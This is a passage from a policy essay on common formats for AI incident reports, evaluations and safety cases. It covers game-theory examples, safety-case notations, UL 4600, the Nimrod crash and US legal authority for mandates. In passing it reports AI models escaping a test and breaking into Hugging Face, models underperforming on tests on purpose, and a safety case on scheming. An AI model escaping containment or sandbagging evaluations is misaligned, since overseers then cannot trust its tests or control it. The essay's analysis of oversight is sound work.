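If the companies can't coordinate, they may both keep their formats or both switch at the same time. Suppose each switches with probability p. Keeping its format then gives a company an average of 4p, since it gains 4 whenever the other switches. Switching gives it 3(1 − p) − p, or 3 − 4p. Neither company has a reason to change its behaviour when these are equal, which happens at p = 3/8. They then reach a common format only 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 of the time, or about 47%, and each gains 1.5 on average, compared with the 3 it would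 have gained by switching at the start.

Once Larkfield knows that Norwick will keep its format, it does better by switching, because it gains 3 instead of 0. A respected outsider therefore only has to name one of the two formats, and both companies will want to use it without any threat of a fine. The outsider could also propose a neutral third format. Each company would lose 1 by switching and still gain 3 overall, so the total would be 6 instead of 7, but neither would have to concede to a competitor. The best theoretical argument for voluntary convergence is that companies that really want a common format will keep to an agreement without being forced.

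Economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) whether an industry could get stuck with an inferior standard because no company wanted to move alone. If all the companies prefer the new standard and know that the others do too, they switch. The last company will follow once the rest have moved, so the one before it can safely move, and the same reasoning works all the way back to the first.

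Companies may fail to adopt a common format when they don't know one another's preferences. A very keen company will go first and hope that others follow, while a mildly keen one will follow but won't risk going first. Two mildly keen companies may therefore wait for each other indefinitely, a problem that Farrell and Saloner call "excess inertia". Talking solves this if the companies agree, but can make matters worse if they disagree. A keen company that might have moved first and drawn a reluctant competitor along may not move once it learns of the reluctance.

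In a 1986 paper, Farrell and Saloner argued that existing users of an old technology can hold back a better one, because newcomers want to be compatible with them. A common AI incident format could face this problem if developers first accumulate years of records in their own formats.

Fourteen months after the Forum's members signed their agreement, its brief still described no common form. Ignorance of one another's preferences is a poor explanation, since the Forum exists so that the large developers can talk. They may have had more urgent work, or they may think a free-text message to the right engineer is good enough. Some of them may also not want their reports to be comparable.

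### A company that gains from obscurity

Now suppose Larkfield's safety record is worse than Norwick's, and avoiding comparison saves Larkfield 5 in lost sales. If the formats stay incompatible, Larkfield gains 5. If it adopts Norwick's format, it gains 4 − 1 = 3. Even if Norwick did all the switching, Larkfield would gain only 4, so it would rather have no common format.

Naming a format no longer helps, because Larkfield will ignore it. Suppose instead that Larkfield has to pay a penalty, P, if it doesn't use the common format. It will switch when

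3 > 5 − P, or P > 2.

With a penalty of 1, it still gets 4 for staying incompatible, which is more than the 3 it gets for being compatible. A penalty of 2 makes it indifferent, so the penalty must be more than 2 to change its choice. If the authorities catch only half of all violations, the fine must be more than 4.

Making the switch easier would not be enough either. Free software that cut the switching cost to zero would raise Larkfield's gain from a common format to 4, still less than 5. Norwick gains 4 from a shared format, so it could in theory pay Larkfield 3 to switch and leave both better off, but it is hard to imagine a developer paying a competitor to publish unflattering results.

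Actual fines might be too small to change a developer's choice. If each unit in the example were worth $1 million, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not change Larkfield's choice, even if it applied to formats. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine of the same size would change it on the third day. For a large developer, the sales at stake could be worth far more than a few million dollars.

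The two versions of the example suggest that voluntary formats will work better for confidential reports of threats and incidents than for published evaluation scores. Developers benefit from learning about a new jailbreak or an agent's unusual escape, and a confidential exchange does not show customers whose record is worse. Published scores affect sales directly, so the developer with the weakest results has the most to gain from an unusual test or scoring method. Most efforts so far fit this pattern. The Forum, SAFE and the federal practices concentrate on threats and incidents, while only STREAM offers a template for published evaluation results.

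### Four routes to compatibility

In *Four Paths to Compatibility* (2012), Farrell and another economist, Timothy Simcoe, describe how industries end up with compatible products through a standards war, negotiation, a dominant adopter or converters. AI has an example of each, though none has progressed very far.

In a standards war, sponsors of rival formats compete for users until one wins. The Forum and SAFE could end up in a mild version of this, since both want companies to send them near misses. Competition might be useful if companies moved to the exchange that produced better analysis. But while it lasted, each exchange would see only some of the incidents, and both could miss a pattern that would be obvious in the combined reports. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both groups, so they are well placed to ask for a common form.

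STREAM is the best example of negotiation, because its drafters consulted people from companies, governments and universities before proposing a template. Negotiation avoids the waste of a standards war but can be slow when participants have money at stake. Simcoe found that the committees that write Internet standards took longer to reach agreement as the Internet became more commercial in the 1990s. AI developers therefore have a reason to agree on the fields in incident reports soon, before they build products and compliance departments around their own versions.

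A dominant adopter can establish a common format by choosing one that everyone else then needs to match. The federal government is the obvious candidate in the United States. Its October definition could become the usual one if the signatories of the Accord told their new auditors to use it. But the government has not used its position to choose a form, and its own agencies have published two descriptions of a control incident. A dominant adopter can also choose a bad format or one that suits its own needs. A format that suited the NSA, for example, might cover stolen data well but patients' postponed operations poorly.

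Converters, such as those Every Eval Ever uses for evaluation records, make compatibility easier to achieve and let companies avoid arguing over whose format to use. They also make agreeing on a standard less urgent, which is a disadvantage if the conversion loses important information. A developer that wants to avoid comparison can also leave fields blank.

Farrell and Saloner suggest that mixing these routes may work best. In a 1988 paper, they compared a committee, in which companies negotiate before they commit themselves, with a market in which any company can commit first and hope that others follow. The committee was slower but more likely to reach agreement, and did better overall. A hybrid did better still, because companies could keep negotiating while each remained free to commit first. In AI, this might mean that developers negotiate fields through the Forum while one of them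 starts publishing its incidents in the OECD's format. But the model assumes that everyone prefers some agreement to none, so it doesn't help with a company like Larkfield in the second example.

### Can buyers, insurers and investors supply the penalty?

In the example, losing a contract worth more than 2 would have the same effect on Larkfield as a fine.

Economic theory offers a hopeful argument. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that buyers can force sellers to disclose bad news by assuming the worst about those that stay silent. Suppose four developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30. If nobody publishes, buyers assume that each scores the average, 60, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. Once they do, buyers expect an average of 40 from the other two, so the developer with 50 publishes as well. Buyers can then infer that the last developer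 did badly.

The argument works only if buyers can compare scores. If each developer can choose its own test, a developer that scored 30 on one test can instead publish a 90 from an easier one, and buyers can't infer much from the published scores. Market pressure could therefore help enforce a common format once somebody has chosen it, but is much less likely to produce one.

Buyers also don't always assume the worst. Alan Mathios studied American salad dressings before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in 1994. Before the law, all the low-fat dressings he studied had labels, while most of the fattiest did not, as the theory predicts. But the fattiest ones lost market share after the law required them to have labels, so at least some shoppers had not worked out what the missing labels meant. Companies that buy AI are more careful than people choosing salad dressing, but safety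 results are much harder to interpret than grams of fat.

Some customers have already agreed on common forms for their suppliers. American colleges and universities use a shared security questionnaire called HECVAT, which has included questions about AI since 2025. A vendor can fill it in once and send it to many institutions, which saves both sides work, as supporters of voluntary convergence would predict. But the questionnaire mainly covers how a vendor protects data and manages its products. It doesn't let a university compare two models' results on the same dangerous-capability test, and a university choosing admissions software may not need to. Most customers worry more about leaks and wrong answers than about whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

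Insurers should want comparable incident reports more than almost anyone, because they need to know how often AI systems fail and how much the failures cost. One start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links insurance for AI agents to audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. An insurer could similarly refuse to cover a hospital's AI booking agent unless the hospital agreed to report failures in a set format. But insurers can also decline the risk, and an insurer that excludes AI claims has no need for better data about them. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability cover. Insurance is also more likely to influence businesses that use AI than the largest developers, which can pay for many losses themselves and could cause some that no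 insurer would cover.

Investors have asked companies for reports more often than they have asked for a particular format. At Apple's annual meeting in 2024, a proposal from the American trade union federation AFL-CIO for a report on the company's use of AI won about 37.5% of the vote. That is high for a proposal that management opposed, but Apple did not have to comply, and the proposal would have let it design the report itself. Investors may also disagree about whether they want comparable reports. Those who own shares in several developers would benefit from seeing which one takes the greatest risks, but a large shareholder in a single weak performer might not want the comparison published.

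Government buyers have the best record of requiring a standard format. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has long made vendors document their security in its templates. Vendors can opt out, but they then give up most federal cloud business. California has a standard disclosure form and factsheet for bidders whose products include generative AI. So a buyer can dictate a format without an industry-wide law, although neither FedRAMP's templates nor California's documents cover the detailed results of dangerous-capability tests.

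The federal government has come close to doing this for model reports. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies that buy large language models to obtain documents from vendors, including a model, system or data card. It did not prescribe a template for the card, so OpenAI and Anthropic can each supply the document they already publish. The office could name a single template when it next revises this guidance, perhaps one that adapts STREAM to other kinds of test. Regulators tried out tagged company accounts in a similar voluntary phase before requiring them.

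A purchasing rule of this kind would work only on developers that want the government's business, and only if agencies were willing to reject a good model because its paperwork was wrong. Britain's experience gives reason to doubt that agencies would do so. Its central government departments are supposed to publish records of their algorithmic tools using a common template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. By January 2025, almost a year after the government announced that the standard would be mandatory, they had published only 33 records.

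## The case against fixing a format now

Few British departments filled in the template for algorithmic tools, but opponents of fixing a format for AI safety evidence worry more about what happens when everyone fills in the form. They argue that the science of testing is too young for anyone to know which questions the form should include. They also expect companies to work hard at answering those questions well, even if the questions don't cover the real dangers.

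A format fixed in late 2024 would already look dated. That November, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that its model does not create unacceptable cyber risks. The template is mostly about how much a model helps a human attacker. The researchers described attacks by AI systems acting on their own as speculative and left them for later research. They also thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could deliberately do badly on a test.

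These were reasonable judgements in 2024. Twenty months later, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, and GPT-6 Astra can now do badly on a test when told to. If a regulator had made the 2024 template compulsory, it would still have been collecting answers about human novices when the models carried out an attack themselves.

A form can also require more precise figures than anyone can justify. Goemans and colleagues chose not to express acceptable risk as a number, because current tests cannot support one. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its own estimates of harm from biological and similar weapons "highly uncertain", though still useful for deciding what to work on first. If a form had a box for expected deaths per year, every company would put a number in it, and readers would compare numbers that the companies did not trust.

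The box-filling argument is that companies improve whatever the form measures. Suppose a regulator required every developer to report its model's score on 20 named hacking problems. Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier, could train its model to refuse those 20 and leave its underlying hacking ability almost unchanged. Letting Larkfield choose its own problems also has a weakness, since it could pick ones that its model happens to fail.

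Safety cases are the hardest of the three to put in a common format because they are arguments, which are much less obviously suited to a form than dates or scores.

### A small safety case

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something a reader can check, such as a test log. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Goemans and colleagues mainly use two kinds of argument, decomposition and substitution. Decomposition splits a broad claim into narrower ones that together cover it, while substitution replaces a claim that is hard to test with a similar one that is easier to test.

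Following their template, Larkfield might argue as follows:

1. The main claim is that Larkfield-2, offered as a monitored online service, does not unacceptably raise the risk of a major cyberattack.
2. Larkfield splits this into a claim about familiar attacks and a claim about new kinds. For new kinds, it offers evidence that it monitors for them and can take the model offline.
3. There are too many familiar attacks to test, so Larkfield picks the easiest route to serious harm. A technically able person with no security training uses the model to find and exploit a flaw in a power company's network. If the model can't help with that, it probably can't help with anything harder.
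4. Larkfield claims that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a junior security professional.
5. It can't test that on a real power company, so it substitutes a claim about its 20 hardest test problems. Junior professionals solved five of them on average, and Larkfield-2 solved none.
6. The evidence is the test log and a report from hired attackers, who could not get into a copy of a company network without doing the difficult steps themselves.

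The case looks fairly convincing, but it depends on at least five assumptions. Goemans and colleagues call the ways a case can fail "defeaters", and most of those below come from their template.

| Larkfield assumes that | It could be wrong because |
|---|---|
| No easier route to serious harm exists | Governments may know of one and keep it secret |
| The 20 problems resemble real intrusions | Larkfield had a commercial reason to choose problems that its model fails |
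| The bar matches what junior professionals can do | People in a paid experiment may try less hard than real attackers |
| The tests drew out the model's full ability | The model had one attempt at each problem, and might have underperformed on purpose |
| Monitoring would catch new kinds of attack in time | The harm could spread before anyone noticed |

Allowing only one attempt per problem matters a lot. If Larkfield-2 solved each of these problems 5% of the time, it would fail all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so a score of zero would not be surprising. But an attacker who could try one problem 50 times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

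Small doubts about each assumption also add up. If a reviewer thinks each of the five assumptions is 90% likely to be true, and that they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Larkfield-2 might still be safe if one of them failed, but the safety case would no longer show it. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats claims as either true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities in future. If a form had only one box to tick per assumption, Larkfield would tick all five, and the form would not show the combined uncertainty.

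### What the notations and templates fix

Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams. Goemans and colleagues used a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence because it is simpler than the main alternative, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by SCSC, a British club of safety engineers, defines six elements. Goals are claims, strategies describe the reasoning, and solutions refer to evidence. The other three are context, assumptions and justifications. One kind of arrow shows support and another shows context. The standard forbids loops, so a claim cannot support itself, even indirectly.

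GSN makes gaps easier to see. An assumption has its own symbol, and a hollow diamond marks a line of argument the author has not developed. If Larkfield drew its case honestly in GSN, a reviewer could find the five assumptions in minutes instead of searching a long report for them.

But a correct diagram can contain a bad argument, and SCSC warns that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true. The cyber template is an example. It supports its claim about new kinds of attack with evidence of monitoring, a procedure for revising the case and an emergency plan. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by safety and law researchers at the University of York, objects that the template attaches this evidence directly to the claim, with no argument in between. GSN's rules allow a direct link, so software that checked the diagram for errors would accept it. The objection is still right in substance,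 because evidence of monitoring shows only that somebody is watching. Larkfield would also have to explain why the people watching would notice an attack soon enough to stop it.

The Object Management Group, a consortium that writes software standards, published the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2018) as a format for exchanging these arguments between computer programs. SACM specifies the parts an argument can have and how to encode them, and it covers both GSN and Claims Arguments Evidence. In SCSC's mapping, for example, a GSN goal becomes an SACM claim, and a GSN assumption becomes a claim labeled "assumed". A converter could therefore preserve most of the structure of Larkfield's case. However, the claims themselves stay in ordinary language, so a computer could list every assumption in a hundred safety cases without being able to determine whether two developers meant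 the same thing by "major cyberattack".

Templates for frontier AI go further by proposing the argument itself. The cyber template fixes the order of the steps, from the main claim to ways of causing harm, then to test problems and results. The developer still decides which attackers to consider, which problems to use and what score would be dangerous, and somebody else sets the acceptable level of risk. The AI Security Institute calls the template a proof of concept that covers only some of the necessary arguments. A full case might also argue that the developer has a good safety culture and properly trained staff.

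Other proposals structure the safety case differently. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case that sets several red lines for dangerous abilities and presents evidence that the model has not crossed them, though they do not claim that this structure would be sufficient. The York researchers divide their example into development, deployment and post-deployment. They point out that engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and that testing is only one part of the argument. Under their approach, Larkfield would have to explain what it did during training to limit the model's hacking ability, which has no obvious place in the cyber template. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* provides a catalogue of types of claims, arguments and evidence instead of a single outline.

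| Proposal | What it standardises | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| GSN | Symbols, links and grammar | Whether the argument is any good |
| SACM | Encoding, so that programs can exchange cases | What the words in a claim mean |
| Cyber template | The steps from a risk to a test result | Acceptable risk, choice of tests, dangerous scores |
| York example | Coverage of the model's whole life | Which hazards to include and how much risk to accept |
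| *A Structured Approach* | Names for types of claim, argument and evidence | Which types a particular case needs |

An official who had to make one outline compulsory today would have to choose between proposals that start a safety case in different places. The York researchers themselves oppose turning safety case arguments into rigid rules, since a case should fit its system and change with it. They still count the lack of industry standards for frontier AI among the biggest obstacles to writing a good case, because developers in other industries can derive specific safety requirements from such standards.

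### What developers publish in 2026

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both publish documents that serve much of the purpose of a safety case, but they organise them differently. Anthropic issued the first Risk Report under the third version of its safety policy in February 2026. The report assesses catastrophic risk from the company's AI systems in general, considering both their capabilities and their safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July contains the company's own rules for the reports' scope, contents, redactions and external review. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request an external review and to approve the choice of reviewers.

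Google DeepMind instead publishes safety reports on particular models, such as Gemini 3 Pro. According to ConductAtlas, which summarises company policies, Google DeepMind's framework also requires an internal governance body to approve a safety case before a model's general release. The company has published at least one full safety case, on scheming, which outsiders reviewed.

A reader therefore can't compare the two companies' reports section by section. Anthropic's covers many models, while Google DeepMind's covers one model and its risk domains. OpenAI and xAI discuss many of the same dangers in system cards, which have their own outlines.

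Anthropic's reports are also some evidence that a company can be candid without a prescribed form. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi describes being sceptical of these reports at first but then finding a lot of new information in them, some of it alarming, that Anthropic did not have to disclose. A company with a form to complete might have disclosed only what the form required. However, the August report runs to 186 pages, and outsiders cannot easily tell what it leaves out.

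One company's format could also spread without anybody deciding that it should. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* expresses hope that other developers will adopt Risk Reports, but notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. If competitors copied Anthropic's outline, it could become the common format even though Anthropic designed it for its own policy.

### The Nimrod's paper safety case

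On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The official inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), is now a standard warning about safety cases, because the aircraft had been declared safe in one.

In a speech to the nuclear industry, the inquiry's chairman, by then a judge, described what had gone wrong (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers, who charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base helped write it, and very few people there knew it existed. The document left 40% of the risks unresolved or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Officials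 signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that writing the safety case became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise". An AI developer whose last five models caused no disaster could easily make the same assumption about the next one.

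Opponents of a fixed format can cite Haddon-Cave's list of 12 common faults in military safety cases. One is that authors wrote them purely for compliance, in a "repetitive, mechanical format" that secretaries at consulting firms sometimes filled in. He also warned about Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), having seen diagrams yards long whose complexity he thought gave readers false comfort. An earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, heard that railway operators wrote safety cases mainly to satisfy the regulations and that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice.

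However, the mechanical format was only one of the 12 faults, and most of the others could do as much damage to a free-form essay. If a standard field on the first page had required the number of unresolved risks, somebody at the PowerPoint session might have asked about the 40%. Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them, but he wanted them to be shorter, written in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and renamed "risk cases" to stop authors from assuming safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* reports that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases as a method.

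The new name was meant to address the real problem of confirmation bias, a danger that Habli, Alexander and Hawkins took seriously in their 2020 review of objections to safety cases. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Any AI template that begins with "the model poses no unacceptable risk" encourages this bias, so a good template would also require the best evidence against the claim.

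### How UL 4600 standardised the questions

The makers of self-driving vehicles faced the "too early" objection before AI developers did. In April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, staff at Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American standards organisation, began discussing a safety standard. They published UL 4600 two years later, before any company was mass-producing a self-driving vehicle and before the industry had settled on a technology or a way to test it.

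UL's solution was to leave the vehicle's design open. "We're standardizing the safety case", the standard's lead technical contributor, Phil Koopman, says in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Most of its 281 pages list things a company should consider, from lightning strikes to black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt. Each item has one of four grades, from "mandatory" to "recommended", and companies can skip any that don't apply to their vehicle. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition, states that the lists are not exhaustive and that meeting every requirement may not be enough.

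A similar list for AI could include questions about whether attackers might try more than once, whether the model might hide its ability, and who chose the test problems. Larkfield could answer in a diagram or an essay, and explain why a question did not apply. Answering them would have exposed the main weaknesses in its safety case without forcing it to use the 2024 template.

UL 4600 is much less useful for comparing products. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by one of the standard's principal contributors, explains that a company doesn't have to show its safety case to anyone outside the company. The assessor must be independent but can be an employee. The assessment report records how far the company met the standard's requirements, but not what the safety case contains. A customer choosing between two self-driving trucks might therefore learn that both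 makers had considered mud on the sensors, but not which truck works better with muddy sensors.

Legislators could add a duty to show the safety case to a regulator. UL Standards & Engagement, which now maintains UL 4600, says the BUILD America 250 Act, a bill in Congress, would require makers of autonomous trucks to establish a safety case. It recommends UL 4600 for this and names a trucking company, Gatik, that already uses it. The organisation is promoting its own standard, and companies' use of it is not evidence that their vehicles crash less often.

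### A short form that can change

Supporters of an early format can accept most of these objections and still reply that a form need not be long or permanent. It could have a dozen fields and a version number, and somebody could revise it every year. For Larkfield's safety case, the fields might include:

- the model version and the kind of service that the case covers
- the definition of a "major cyberattack"
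- the tests, with the number of attempts and the time limit
- every assumption without evidence behind it, and the best evidence against the main claim
- who reviewed the case, and what would make it lapse

The argument would stay in whatever form suited it. Even these few fields would have saved Google DeepMind's reviewers from inventing a definition of "severe harm". Medicines regulators similarly use a standard application file with room for a company's own reasoning.

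Versioning works best if each new version adds fields and keeps the old definitions. Readers can still use old reports, which will have some blanks. If version 1 counts each run of a test as an attempt and version 2 counts each hour, a table that mixes the two would be misleading. UL expected to update its standard every year or two, and lets companies keep using an older version for a reasonable period. AI developers are used to this kind of change, since Google DeepMind issued four versions of its safety framework in under two years.

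Revision can be slow, though, when a standard starts with the wrong structure. The first version of SACM, released in January 2013, joined two separately designed models for arguments and evidence. Its maintainers drafted a better integration that summer but found the change too big for a minor update, so their 2015 version mostly fixed smaller problems. The integrated version came out in March 2018, five years after the first. The Object Management Group's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) page lists three more formal versions since then and a trial version from September 2026. A standard can recover from a poor start, but five years is a long time in AI. Incorporation by reference can slow revision further, since it ties a US rule to one edition of a standard.

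However, waiting makes a common format harder to adopt, because each 186-page Risk Report gives Anthropic's staff more reason to keep their own outline, and Google DeepMind's staff are building habits around theirs. A small form now is the better compromise, since mistakes in a dozen fields are fairly easy to correct.

The case against fixing a format now has little force for incident reports. Basic fields such as dates will stay useful, and a company can't train its model to improve the answers. Categories of harm will change, but an "other" box and an annual revision can deal with that. Companies could still describe serious events as minor ones, but they could also do that in a free-form letter.

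The case against fixing a format now is about half right for evaluations. A regulator could safely set what testers must disclose, though testers would still measure things differently. It should be much slower to name the tests themselves, because companies would know from a compulsory list exactly what to train for.

For safety cases, the reply justifies the short form and perhaps a list of questions in the style of UL 4600, but not a compulsory outline for the argument. Version numbers also don't solve the Nimrod problem. A company that already believes its model is safe can fill in any version of a form thoughtlessly, unless the form goes to a reader with the time and authority to send it back.

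## What legal authority a format mandate needs

Officials need legal authority to reject a badly completed form, and separate authority to design the form. Few of the bodies that might set a common format for AI safety evidence have both. Most have only some of the five powers that matter: to demand a report, set its content, set its format, check it and punish noncompliance.

### Who holds which power

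The table lists the provision behind each power. "None" means that no law grants it.

| Candidate | Demand | Content | Form | Checking | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Defense Production Act, s. 705, for national defence; no current order applies it to AI models | Same | Same | Same | Same: up to $10,000, a year in prison or both |
| NIST and its AI centre, CAISI | None | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary templates | Tests by agreement | None |
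| White House task force | None | None | None | None | None |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Securities Exchange Act, s. 13(a), for public companies | s. 13(a), to protect investors | s. 13(b) | s. 21(a) | s. 21(d) |
| Federal buyers | Contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation | Contract terms | Contract terms | Contract terms | Loss of the contract; False Claims Act |
| California | Business and Professions Code, s. 22757.13 | Same | Partly, same section | No compulsory audit | s. 22757.15 |
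| New York, from January 2027 | General Business Law, art. 44-B | Same | Probably, through rules under the same article | No compulsory audit | Same article |
| European Commission's AI Office | AI Act, arts. 53, 55 and 91 | Annex XI, which the Commission can amend under art. 53(6) | Summaries of training data only, art. 53(1)(d) | Arts. 91 and 92 | Art. 101 |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | None | None | Tests by agreement | None |
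| OECD | None over companies | Recommendations | Recommendations | None | None |
| ISO | None | Voluntary standards | Voluntary standards | None | None |

The SEC and federal buyers have the fullest rows, but neither regulates AI safety. SEC forms are meant to inform investors, so a company could leave out a near miss that would not affect its share price. Federal buyers can bind only vendors that want a contract, but a vendor that knowingly makes false claims for payment can owe three times the government's losses.

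The AI Office already has one binding form. Article 53 of the AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training data "according to a template provided by the AI Office", which issued the template in July 2025. The Act has no such wording for incident reports. For evaluations, the Commission could use Annex XI, which lists what developers must put in their technical documentation, including evaluation results for the most capable models. The Commission can amend this list unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, so it could add the number of attempts and the treatment of refusals without a new law. Developers give this documentation to the AI Office on request and don't have to publish it, so officials could compare models but customers could not.

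California has an easily overlooked power over the form of incident reports. Its Office of Emergency Services must set up a "mechanism" for submitting them, and an online form with compulsory fields would be a natural choice. The state's provisions for checking are weaker. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that legislators in California and New York dropped compulsory outside evaluation from their bills before the final text. Illinois kept that requirement.

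The White House task force that announced the deadlines in the AI companies' Accord cannot enforce them. According to CSIS, testing models before release under a June 2026 executive order is also voluntary, and CAISI tests models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI by agreement. Yet on 12 June the government used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. It could therefore cut off many of a model's users, but it had no general power to make the developer fill in a form. The Commerce Department could attach reporting conditions to an export licence, but only for developers that need one.

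### The steps for a US form

The Commerce Department would need clear statutory authority before it could require the invented developer Larkfield and all its competitors to report incidents on one 12-field form.

The Supreme Court made that step harder in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Fishing companies objected to paying for observers whom a federal agency required on their boats. The statute allowed the agency to require observers but did not clearly say who would pay. For 40 years, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice known as Chevron deference. The Court ended that practice, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency that inferred a power to prescribe forms from a general duty to promote safe AI would probably lose in court. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this problem because it lists "formats"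 among what the Under Secretary may prescribe.

Congress also has to guide the agency's choices. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), challengers argued that Congress had given the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) too much freedom to set the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme 6–3 because Congress had set both a general policy and limits on the FCC's discretion. A law that let an agency design forms for reports Congress had already described should easily pass this test. A law that told Commerce to collect whatever AI information it found useful would be riskier.

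In the same case, the Court allowed the FCC to rely on a private company to work out the subsidy budget because the FCC kept the final say. An agency could likewise take its 12 fields from a standards body such as ISO, as long as officials were free to change or reject them.

The form would next need review under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which covers identical questions put to ten or more people or companies. The agency publishes a proposed form for 60 days of comment and then sends it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which normally has another 60 days to decide. Approval lasts at most three years, and OMB has to approve any substantial change. An agency that made substantial changes to a short AI form every year would therefore need OMB's approval each time.

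The small number of frontier developers doesn't by itself exempt an agency from the Paperwork Reduction Act. The White House Accord has only six signatories, but OMB's regulations presume that questions sent to most of an industry reach at least ten people, even if the industry is smaller than that. The Act also covers voluntary forms, so a NIST template that companies fill in and return may need approval too.

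If the agency skips this step, it cannot punish anyone for ignoring the form. Courts have generally held that this protection does not excuse people from duties that Congress imposed. Under a law that required incident reports, Larkfield would still have to report the double-booked operating theatres, but the agency could not punish it for sending a letter instead of the form.

### Compelled speech

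A form that passes all those tests can still violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Since *Zauderer* (1985), courts have been fairly lenient when the government requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome. When the government compels people to express opinions, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

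The most relevant precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year whether their rules defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they dealt with such posts. A federal appeals court held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies express views on contested subjects in terms the state had chosen. California agreed in February 2025 not to enforce the provisions, but the companies still have to publish their terms of service.

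This matters for formats because the state's categories were part of the problem. An earlier case distinguished even more clearly between requiring companies to report and dictating their words. The SEC required companies to investigate whether their products contained minerals that had financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and to describe some products as not "found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected the compulsory description but left most of the reporting duty in place.

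For an AI incident form, requiring the date and the number of people injured looks legally safe. Requiring an answer on whether a model showed "harmful bias" is more doubtful, as is requiring a safety case to state that the remaining risk is "unacceptable". A regulator could reduce the legal risk by asking for the facts behind a judgement and having its own staff apply the label. It could also keep the reports confidential. In a 2011 case about an investment adviser's filings, the same court was less troubled by compelled disclosure when the SEC was the only audience.

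Courts have only begun to apply these rules to AI. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a district judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes, which allowed AI parody only with a label. The label's text had to be as large as the largest other text in the video, and the judge found that the label could fill the whole screen. A format rule can therefore fail because of the burden it creates, even when the required disclosure is simple.

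xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and in March 2026 a district judge declined to block the law while the case continued. That is encouraging for factual disclosure, but a summary of data is a long way from an argument about catastrophic risk. Colorado might have produced another precedent, but it rewrote its AI law before any court ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

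### The 2023 reporting order

The federal government has required AI developers to report safety results once, under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, powerful "dual-use" models. The reports had to cover training plans, protection of the model's weights, and red-team test results. The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

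Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. Section 705 lets the president demand information needed to administer the Act, and the Commerce Department regularly uses it to survey defence suppliers. In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had begun using Section 705 to collect AI developers' test results.

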